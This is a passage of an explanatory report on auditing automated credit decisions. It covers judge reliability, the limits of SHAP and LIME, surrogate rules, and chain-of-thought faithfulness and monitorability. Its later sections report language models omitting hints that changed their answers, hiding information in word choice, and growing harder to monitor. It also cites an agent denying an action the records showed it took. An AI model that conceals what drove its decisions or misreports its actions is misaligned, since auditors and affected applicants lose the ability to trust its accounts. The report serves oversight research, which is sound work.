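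Both judges were consistent. The one in *PROBE* repeated its labels more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini repeated its verdict on 98.2% of Im's conversations. An organisation cannot find out whether a judge is right by running it twice.

The human figures probably differ so much because the people in *PROBE* judged one rule at a time, while Im's annotators judged an entire conversation against an entire policy. Models may benefit from narrow questions too. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared models with three annotators on 200 records of coding agents. The models agreed well with the annotators on narrow checks but struggled when they had to track every action through a long log. But the judge in *PROBE* did badly on narrow questions, so splitting a policy into separate rules doesn't guarantee good judgments.

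A high agreement rate can also mislead. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule-based check with a language-model judge on whether agents' records supported their answers. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 records. The check found support in 20.9% of cases and the judge in 6.4%, and two checkers finding support at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

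### Testing the checker with planted violations

An organisation can measure a checker's errors by planting violations in known places. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *CompliBench* with 318 simulated customer-service conversations about flights, healthcare and insurance. They secretly altered some of the agent's instructions so that it broke the real ones at known points. The conversations averaged about 17 turns and four violations each. The judges being tested received the correct guidelines. For each turn, they had to identify the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it.

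| Judge | Planted violations missed | Conversations judged correctly at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16–22% | 28–47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5–9% | 49–57% |
| Small model trained for the task | 11–13% | 39–51% |

The ranges cover the three subjects. Among the GPT-5 errors that the researchers reviewed, the most common was applying the wrong guideline to a turn. The researchers kept only alterations that another model failed to detect, so these violations were probably harder to find than ordinary ones. Newer models may do better, but an organisation can find out only by running such a test on its own records and rules.

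The test also needs correct cases, since a checker that rejects everything will catch every planted violation. Im describes a checker that reviewed an agent's changes before they took effect. It rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly on the ground that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status was at character 950 of the order data, but the software gave the checker only the first 800 characters. A few correct cases with long records would have exposed the fault.

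For R2, the auditor could test the checker on an edited copy of the March records. If the auditor deletes an officer's decision from a complete review log, or moves it to a time after the letter, the checker should return a breach verdict. If the auditor deletes the whole log for a day, it should return "undecidable". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests counting correct "undecidable" verdicts and false findings of a breach separately, because a checker may do well on one and badly on the other.

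If the checker catches all 20 planted breaches of one kind, the 95% lower bound on the share it would catch is 86% (0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86). This bound applies only to breaches like the planted ones.

The 1% bound for the letters assumes that the reader recognises every violation. If a test with planted violations shows that the reader catches only half, finding no violations in 300 letters rules out only violation rates above about 2%.

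## Why feature attributions cannot show which rule was applied

Replaying the refusal of 12 March doesn't show how the model arrived at the score of 0.15, so lenders often try to explain such scores with a feature attribution. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes this as nearly standard practice in credit risk management. But two systems with different rules can have exactly the same attributions, so an auditor can't tell from the attributions alone which rule was applied.

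### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model around one case. To explain the 0.15, the software would create thousands of altered copies of the application, with a higher income, say, or one fewer missed payment. It would run each copy through the lender's model and collect the scores. It would then look for a simple formula g, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that makes this total as small as possible:

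Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's score for copy z, g(z) is the formula's estimate of that score, and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the real application. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

LIME approximates the model near one applicant with a straight-line formula. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is far from a straight line even there, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the model and reporting the result with the explanation.

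SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline, such as the average score. The software starts from the baseline and introduces the applicant's real values one at a time, noting how far each one moves the score. Since the movement can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The contribution of input i is:

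φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n is the total number of inputs. The term v(S) is the model's expected score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

If the average score were 0.06, SHAP might assign +0.07 to a missed card payment, +0.03 to the postcode and −0.01 to income, which brings the total to 0.15. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only contributions of this additive kind with three properties:

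- The contributions add up to the whole gap.
- An input that is absent gets nothing.
- If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution doesn't fall.

Calculating the values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

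### Two rules with the same attribution

Suppose one system refuses an applicant only if flags A and B are both present, while another refuses if either is. A might be a missed payment and B a recent change of address. Write 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and take an applicant with both flags and a baseline with neither. Both systems refuse. The table shows how much each flag changes the result as SHAP adds it:

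| Order | A under "and" | B under "and" | A under "or" | B under "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B first, then A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the flags are added one at a time, the second always causes the refusal under "and", and the first does under "or". Averaging over the two orders gives each flag 0.5 under either rule, so an auditor who sees these attributions cannot tell which rule the system applied. The applicant can't tell either, and so doesn't know whether removing one flag would be enough to get the loan, as it would under "and", or whether both must be removed, as "or" requires.

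A decision log that records "refuse if A and B: fired" shows which rule was applied. A test application with flag A alone also shows this, because the first system approves it and the second refuses it. One test is enough because there are only two candidate rules. If the rule could be any combination of conditions on the two flags, the auditor would have to test all four combinations of flag values, and with 20 flags there would be over a million. The test also has to run on the version of the system that made the decision.

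SHAP is working as intended when it gives the equal split. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports a study in which 33 people divided the blame for a "sickness score" among a patient's symptoms. The scores came from four simple models, including an "and" version and an "or" version, and the people's consensus agreed with the Shapley values in all twelve cases. SHAP shares out credit sensibly, but that doesn't show which rule produced the result.

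A different baseline would change the numbers in this example without helping much. Suppose the comparison group is a population in which each flag occurs independently in 20% of people. SHAP then gives each flag 0.48 under "and" and 0.32 under "or". The average refusal rate is 4% under "and" and 36% under "or", and each flag gets half of the gap between that rate and 1 because both rules treat the two flags identically. The attribution therefore adds nothing to the refusal rate, which the lender could count directly.

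LIME can also give different numbers for the two rules. If the real application has a weight of 1, each copy with one flag a weight of 0.5, and the copy with neither a weight of 0.25, an ordinary weighted fit gives each flag 0.67 under "and" and 0.33 under "or". With equal weights, all four coefficients are 0.5 again. To infer a rule from a coefficient, the auditor would need to know the weights and already have a short list of possible rules.

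### Adding interactions between inputs

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, concede that attributions "don't reveal the logic of the network beyond base feature importance". They propose scoring combinations of inputs as well as individual inputs. In a film review, for example, "not" and "good" have an effect together that neither has alone.

*Explainable AI for Trees* describes a similar method for pairs, and it does separate the two rules. The interaction between A and B is the result with both flags, minus the results with each flag alone, plus the result with neither:

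- "and": 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1
- "or": 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

The positive number means that the flags do more together than separately, and the negative one means that the second flag is redundant.

Measuring interactions between pairs of inputs works for two flags but fails for some slightly larger rules. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) points out that under a majority rule, the Shapley interaction of every pair is zero, although the inputs plainly interact. Similarly, when an applicant with four flags is compared with a baseline of none, each flag gets 0.25 and each pair gets an interaction of zero, whether the system refuses at two flags or at three. An auditor could add interactions among three or four inputs, but would eventually be reconstructing the full rule, which the log could have recorded in one line.

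### General results and their assumptions

The two-flag example can be worked out without a theorem, but real models have many inputs, most of which take more than two values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's contribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, both have these properties.

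The main theorem also assumes that the input in question varies over a continuous range, though the researchers expect the result to extend to inputs with more than a few separate values. It further assumes that the baseline includes values away from the applicant's own, and that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and differently elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

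Under these assumptions, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the applicant. If SHAP gives income a contribution of −0.01, the model could either lower or raise its score when income rises slightly. An auditor who knows only the attribution has no guarantee of doing better than a random guess about which the lender's model does. A contribution of zero also doesn't show that the model ignores an input.

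For example, a lender might refuse applicants whose own account of past defaults conflicts with the credit bureau's. Flag A means the bureau reports a default, flag B means the applicant declares one, and the system refuses if exactly one flag is present. It therefore approves an applicant with both flags. If the baseline is an applicant with neither flag, SHAP gives each flag a contribution of zero, even though removing either one would change the approval to a refusal.

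The theorem concerns the worst case, and real training methods might avoid the models on which attributions fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They asked whether attributions could show in which direction to change an input, and whether the model was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks but also failed in many cases, and nothing indicated beforehand which ones.

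*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) compares what an auditor knows before and after receiving an explanation. Beforehand, the auditor knows the model's general type and its output for one applicant, so many models remain possible. The paper calls an explanation informative if it makes this set of possible models less complex, measured by how well the models in the set could fit random labels.

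SHAP is provably not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is below 2,000 euros, and its depth is the largest number of tests on any path. The SHAP values for one applicant depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one value with that applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate all those cases in tiny regions and give almost any output elsewhere. If the depth is limited, SHAP becomes informative, because the tree no longer has enough branches to do this.

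This measure is strict, since an explanation can rule out some models and still count as uninformative. Even so, a lender that gives auditors SHAP values should also give them evidence of how simple the model is. For gradient-based methods, which measure how fast the score changes with each input, the lender could instead show that the explanation stays nearly the same for similar applicants.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes-or-no inputs (like the flags) from four up, there are rules under which an irrelevant input gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one in at least one case. An input is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the result. The proof does not establish how common such rules are in lending.

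### When methods disagree about the same decision

An organisation also has to choose an attribution method, and different methods can explain the same decision differently. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), Rawal, Fu and colleagues applied four methods to one prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes, and there is no true attribution to check them against.

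*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how small changes to the applicant's data affect the model's output, while SHAP divides the difference between that output and a baseline among the features. But disagreement lets an organisation pick the most convenient of several defensible explanations, even though it has no choice about whether R3 fired.

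In credit, the methods agree better on which inputs matter than on their order. Pratama and Tseng trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.43, which could have arisen by chance. The researchers also worry that income had a positive contribution for about half the applicants and a negative one for the rest, though some variation is expected because a low income should raise the predicted risk and a high income should lower it.

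Feature attributions depend on the model as well as the explanation method. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that, in credit-card data from Taiwan, the strongest and weakest inputs kept similar SHAP rankings across models, while those in the middle often moved. It cautions lenders against citing an input with an unstable ranking as a consistent driver of refusals. The third or fourth reason in a refusal letter could easily be based on such an input.

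Even a routine choice about data can change an attribution. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, Patel then replaced exact ages with the midpoints of age bands and explained the same 120 predictions again. Between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, had a large change in the SHAP value for age while the predicted class stayed the same. A change counted as large if it exceeded 95% of the changes from re-running SHAP on the original data.

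The order of importance hardly changed, so a report listing only the top three inputs would have been almost the same. Patel shows that, for SHAP, using age bands amounts to giving the model slightly different people to explain, so some change is reasonable. LIME's results were less consistent when it was run repeatedly on the same data, and in four of six conditions the age bands changed its raw value for age no more than re-running it did. A lender that keeps attributions should therefore record the method, its settings, the baseline, the random seed and the exact form of the inputs.

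A dishonest organisation can also make an unfair model's attributions look fair, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### Surrogate rules extracted from a model

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that software fits to the outputs of a complex one. Unlike a list of numbers, it reads like a written rule: "if the amount is above 900 euros and the device is new, block the payment".

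*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) recommends extracting such rules weekly for the compliance files of a bank's fraud detector. It rates rule extraction 5 out of 5 for auditability and 4 out of 5 for fidelity, meaning how closely the rules match the model. The ratings come from the literature and expert judgment, and the bank is a representative profile, so nobody measured how often the extracted rules were right.

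A surrogate that agrees with the model on 95% of 10,000 decisions misstates 500 of them. Suppose a lender's system refuses applicants with both A and B, but the surrogate says "refuse if A or B":

| Flags | Applicants | System | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9,000 | approves | approve |
| Exactly one | 500 | approves | refuse |
| Both | 500 | refuses | refuse |

The surrogate gives the wrong result for every applicant with exactly one flag. It gives the right result for the 500 applicants with both flags, but by the wrong rule, so a compliance officer who used it to explain the refusals would misinform every refused applicant. With only two flags, the software would probably find the true rule. But a readable tree has to leave out most of what a large model does, and that can include a distinction like this one.

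The overall agreement rate can hide even worse errors when one result is rare. The fraud detector in the bank's profile handles about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which 0.08% are fraudulent. It catches 83% of the fraud, and 71% of the transactions it flags are fraudulent, so it must flag about 3,900 transactions a day, or 0.09% of the total. A surrogate with the single rule "allow everything" would agree with it 99.9% of the time but be wrong about every flagged transaction.

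A surrogate can still give staff a rough picture of a complex model. If the bank puts one in a compliance file, it should label the surrogate as an approximation, give its date and the model version, and report how often it agrees with the model, separately for blocked and allowed transactions. The surrogate should never replace the log entry for an individual decision. The lender doesn't need a surrogate for R1 and R2 because it already has their exact text.

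### What attributions are good for

Pratama and Tseng call an attribution "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it", and that evidence can be valuable. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME, an attribution method, showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a quirk of its data that its accuracy score did not reveal.

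"Why Should I Trust You?" cites a medical dataset in which a patient's identification number happened to predict the diagnosis. A model trained on it would perform very well in testing and fail on new patients. An engineer might never notice the problem from the predictions, but would immediately be suspicious of an explanation that listed the identification number.

For the lender, an attribution can suggest which question to ask next:

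| What the attribution shows | What to check |
|---|---|
| A very large contribution from income | Compare the recorded income with the payslip, in case someone mistyped it |
| A large contribution from postcode | Re-run the application with other postcodes and see whether the score falls below the limit |
| A contribution from an input the policy forbids | Check the recorded inputs to see whether the model received it |

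The check then provides the evidence. If changing only the postcode lowers the score from 0.15 to 0.11, the postcode made the difference between refusal and approval in that model version, whatever attribution SHAP or LIME gave it. A small attribution doesn't justify skipping an important check, because an input with an attribution of zero can still change the result.

Bilodeau and colleagues also propose repeated queries of this kind as the remedy. They prove that enough queries can reliably reveal whether a model is sensitive to an input, if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change. In their example, with ten inputs, about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in an input moved the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A lender that runs its own model can easily make that many queries, but they may be expensive for an outsider who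 pays for each one.

### Using models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly. Günther and colleagues recount that she called for an end to post-hoc explanations for such decisions because they can be "misleading and often wrong". Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, partly agree, writing that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

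Suppose the lender replaces its model with a short scorecard. Every applicant starts at 0.04. A missed payment in the past year adds 0.06, and credit-card debt above 80% of the limit adds 0.05. An applicant with both gets 0.15, and R3 leads to a refusal. The missed payment alone would give 0.10 and the card debt alone 0.09, both below the refusal threshold of 0.12, so the lender refused this applicant because both were present. The log can record each step, so a reader doesn't need an attribution to tell whether the refusal required both problems or just one.

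This explains the score, but the lender still needs a log to prove that it used this scorecard on 12 March. The scorecard also doesn't explain why a missed payment should add 0.06, just as MYCIN could apply its rule about tetracycline even though the medical reason wasn't in the system. A model can also be simple in form but too large to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a weighted sum in which hundreds of inputs matter.

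The main drawback of readable models is lower accuracy, though the size of the loss varies. According to Pratama and Tseng, past studies of credit scoring found that combinations of decision trees beat logistic regression, a standard readable model, by a "material but not overwhelming" margin. Further complexity helped little in their own test. Their most elaborate model caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults than a well-tuned random forest, which itself combines many trees and is hard to read.

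A simple model can also mislead people about which inputs matter. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes an experiment with invented health outcomes that depended only on age and body mass index. Very low and very high body mass were both dangerous, a pattern that a linear model cannot represent. The linear model in the experiment compensated by putting much of its weight on inputs that had no effect, while the more complex tree model used only the two that did. Someone reading the linear model's weights would have known exactly how it calculated its predictions but drawn the wrong conclusion about the causes of illness.

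A lender can compare a scorecard with its current model by running both on the same past loans. If the scorecard would have missed only a few more defaults, the lender has little reason to keep a model whose scores it can't explain.

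## What a language model's own account of its reasoning is worth

Suppose the lender has a language model read each applicant's bank statements, which a short scorecard can't do, and rate the person's finances as stable or unstable. The lender refuses anyone rated unstable. Unlike the model behind R3, a language model can write its reasons in ordinary sentences. These may look like an officer's notes on the case, so the lender may want to enter them in the decision log as the reason for the refusal.

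### Reasons written before and after the answer

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. If the lender asks the model to justify the rating after receiving it, the reply is a post-hoc explanation.

A language model produces text one token at a time and calculates each token from all the text before it, so a chain of thought written before the rating can influence it. An explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the rating, though it may still correctly describe what did.

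The bank statements are inputs to the rating along with the chain of thought, so something in them can affect the rating without appearing in the chain of thought. Suppose the saved text reads "two missed rent payments in January, so unstable". If nobody has altered it, which a reader probably can't tell from the text alone, it is a true record of what the model wrote. But the missed payments may not have decided the rating. The model might have given the same rating without them because of the applicant's surname.

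Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful. Each needs a different test:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes plausible reasons for it | Plant a cue that changes the answer and see whether the text mentions it |
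| The model needs the extra calculation that writing allows, but the words don't describe that calculation | Damage the text and see whether the answers get worse |
| The model hides information in its choice or order of words | Rephrase the text and see whether the answers get worse |

A model's later account of what it did can be false even about plain facts. In October 2026, OpenAI described a case where an agent denied taking an action that the records showed it had taken.

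### Planting a hint

In the planted-cue test, a researcher usually asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a note that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If it gives only other reasons for choosing B, it has probably left out what changed the model's answer.

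*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier uses of this method. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models cues such as answers attributed to an authority, and found that the models followed the cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models that reason at length before answering. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail are not signs that a chain of thought is faithful.

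Those models are now old. Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. When a hint had changed the answer, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

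Some models that did not mention the hint may not have been influenced by it. A model can give different answers to identical requests, so a few may have switched to the hinted answer by chance. This probably explains only a minority of cases, because the hint pointed to only one of each question's three wrong answers.

The lender can run the same kind of test. It could add a note to an applicant's file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, then run the file several times with the note and several times without it. If the rating is usually "stable" without the note and "unstable" with it, the note affects the rating, whatever reasons the model gives. But the lender can test only the cues it thinks of. In a real application, nobody has planted a cue, so the lender doesn't know what the model's explanation might have left out.

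### How the count depends on the judge

Someone also has to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer:

- A program that searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
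- The same program, with a panel of three language models to judge the cases it had missed, found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

The gap between the panel method and Sonnet depended heavily on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the panel method | Acknowledged, by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
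| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Information about the grading | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Leaked or stolen information | 88.4% | 79.4% |

A model might write "the professor suggests B, but let me check the chemistry" and then argue for B from the chemistry alone. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet may not, because the text doesn't give the professor's opinion as a reason. In 883 cases with professor hints, the panel method found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened in only two.

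Both methods are defensible, since one tests for a mention and the other for a stated reason. But the choice can change which model looks most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet's judgments. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% by the panel method and 74.8% by Sonnet's judgments. It scored 39% in Anthropic's study, although that study also used different prompts and a different version of the model. An auditor therefore can't check a supplier's claim that its model is "95% faithful" unless the supplier specifies the test and the decision rule.

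Customers usually see only the final answer, which may leave out even more. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words linked to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0% of the chains of thought contained such words, but none of its 819 answers did. These figures are rough because the search would miss a paraphrase, and some of its words, such as "source" and "evaluation", can easily appear in text unrelated to the hint. But the gap is large enough to suggest that an organisation that saves the answers but not the chains of thought will often lose the only visible trace of an influence.

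A chain of thought that refers to an applicant's surname is more useful to the lender than one that doesn't, because it suggests what to test, as a feature attribution does. The model may still be reacting to surnames even if no chain of thought refers to them.

Suppose a lender forbids its model to consider nationality. A year of chains of thought that never mention nationality would not show that the model obeyed. The lender would do better to remove nationality from the documents before the model reads them, and to log the exact text the model received. An auditor could then check whether the model had that information, though clues such as transfers to a foreign bank might remain.

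### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test has four steps:

1. A model receives a case, such as a description of a patient, and gives an answer ("heart disease") and an explanation.
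2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset that differs in one or two features, such as age.
3. A second model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer the similar case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether each guess was right.

The researchers then calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

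gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37% averaged over five predictors. In absolute terms, the predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

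The researchers tested whether the predictors had learned only about the cases in general, rather than about the particular model. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. The overall result also held when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations addressed to the user.

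Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and models predict model behavior. They compared chains of thought with reasons that the models gave after answering. When a weaker model made the predictions, the chains of thought raised its accuracy by an average of 30.2 percentage points and the later reasons by 31.5. For a stronger model, the figures were 14.9 and 15.6. The explanations came from old models such as GPT-4, so newer models may differ. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an explanation is more informative because the model wrote it before answering.

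Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations also led all five predictors to guess wrong, which matters for individual decisions. The rates were highest for very small models, but GPT-5.2's was still 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.4%.

In one such failure, GPT-5.2 was given a trolley problem in which a vehicle could either continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue. Its stated reasons were that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women. The explanation implied that GPT-5.2 would continue again, but it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

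If a decision log contained only the first case, the explanation would look sound, because it states a general principle and the decision fits it. The problem appears only when someone tests the similar case.

So the average gain doesn't show whether the explanation of a particular decision is reliable. At GPT-5.2's error rate, about 770 of every 10,000 explanations would be highly misleading, and a reader couldn't identify them from their wording. The lender's rate could be higher or lower, since GPT-5.2's rate comes from other tasks and from pairs of cases the researchers selected.

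An explanation can also predict well and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose the lender's model reacts to postcodes, and people in some postcodes tend to have low incomes. An explanation that cites low income would correctly predict the ratings of most similar applicants, but it would give this applicant the wrong reason, and a pay rise might not change the rating.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task. In a task about predicting people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two cases differed in education, while differences in sex or race had almost no effect. The failures don't seem to come mainly from hidden prejudice, which is reassuring, but a refused applicant would most want to know how those relevant features were used.

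### Newer models are harder to monitor

Chains of thought are probably more trustworthy on hard problems. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's safety researchers on their gdmalignment blog, accepts that chains of thought are often unfaithful, but says this happens mostly on easy tasks that the model could do without them. If a task requires a lot of reasoning, the model has to write that reasoning down to succeed, so the text should be informative.

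This argument does little to help the lender, because a current model can easily rate a bank statement as stable or unstable, and could probably do it without writing anything first. The argument also weakens as models learn to do more without a chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this using maths problems, with difficulty rated by time. Without a chain of thought, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle problems rated at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

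That result appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September. The report also describes a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can detect what a model is doing, here from its chain of thought. Much of the decrease occurred in ordinary tests, where nobody had encouraged Astra to hide anything. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote longer chains of thought, most of the decrease disappeared.

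In two groups of tests, the gap remained even for longer texts. One group, made up of health questions, resembled the hint experiment. The researchers changed the questions in ways that shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chains of thought appeared unrelated to the changes. Astra's final answers mentioned such changes more often than its predecessor's did. This is the opposite of what Young found in the open-weight models, and a reason to keep both the chain of thought and the final answer if the lender can obtain them.

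Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' lack of such control as reassuring. In the test, a model has to solve a problem while writing its chain of thought in a certain way, such as entirely in lowercase. For texts of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As Davies and Bearman point out, a model with this ability doesn't necessarily use it to mislead anyone. But the ability gives readers less reason to trust that the text is a by-product of the model's reasoning.

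OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. Better compliance does not make the model's chain of thought a better record of why it gave an answer.

Other developers report milder versions of the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this, together with the model's skill at completing hidden tasks unnoticed, as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models" but describes its chain of thought as legible and informative.

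Models will probably continue to become harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) also expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The study relies on two indirect measures, which it describes as imperfect: what models can do without a chain of thought, and how well they can control one.

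Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in three models whose chains of thought had become less useful to monitors, and in some models that had no such problem. The result is promising for monitors that look for misconduct, but it would help less with a decision log, because a text can be informative about a rating without having caused it.

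An organisation that buys access to a model can't easily check any of this. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three developers reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that their disclosures rest largely on private evaluations. Developers also have reasons to withhold the full chain of thought, since competitors could use it to train their own models. Before planning to save the chain of thought, the lender should therefore find out whether it can obtain the original text or only a summary. A summary would be one step further removed from the model's reasoning, so the log should label it as a summary.

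### A "decision log" that contains an explanation

Some products call an explanation a record. *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Filtered Decision Log" for AI agents that consult several sources before giving advice. This log is a panel next to the agent's answer, not a decision log as defined here. The panel contains a short rationale, a ranked list of the sources, and a label of high, medium or low for each source's relevance.

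Software calculates the ranking after the agent has answered. It converts each source, each step of the agent's written reasoning and the final answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar they are. The usual score is:

score = 0.4 × A + 0.3 × B + 0.2 × C + 0.1 × D

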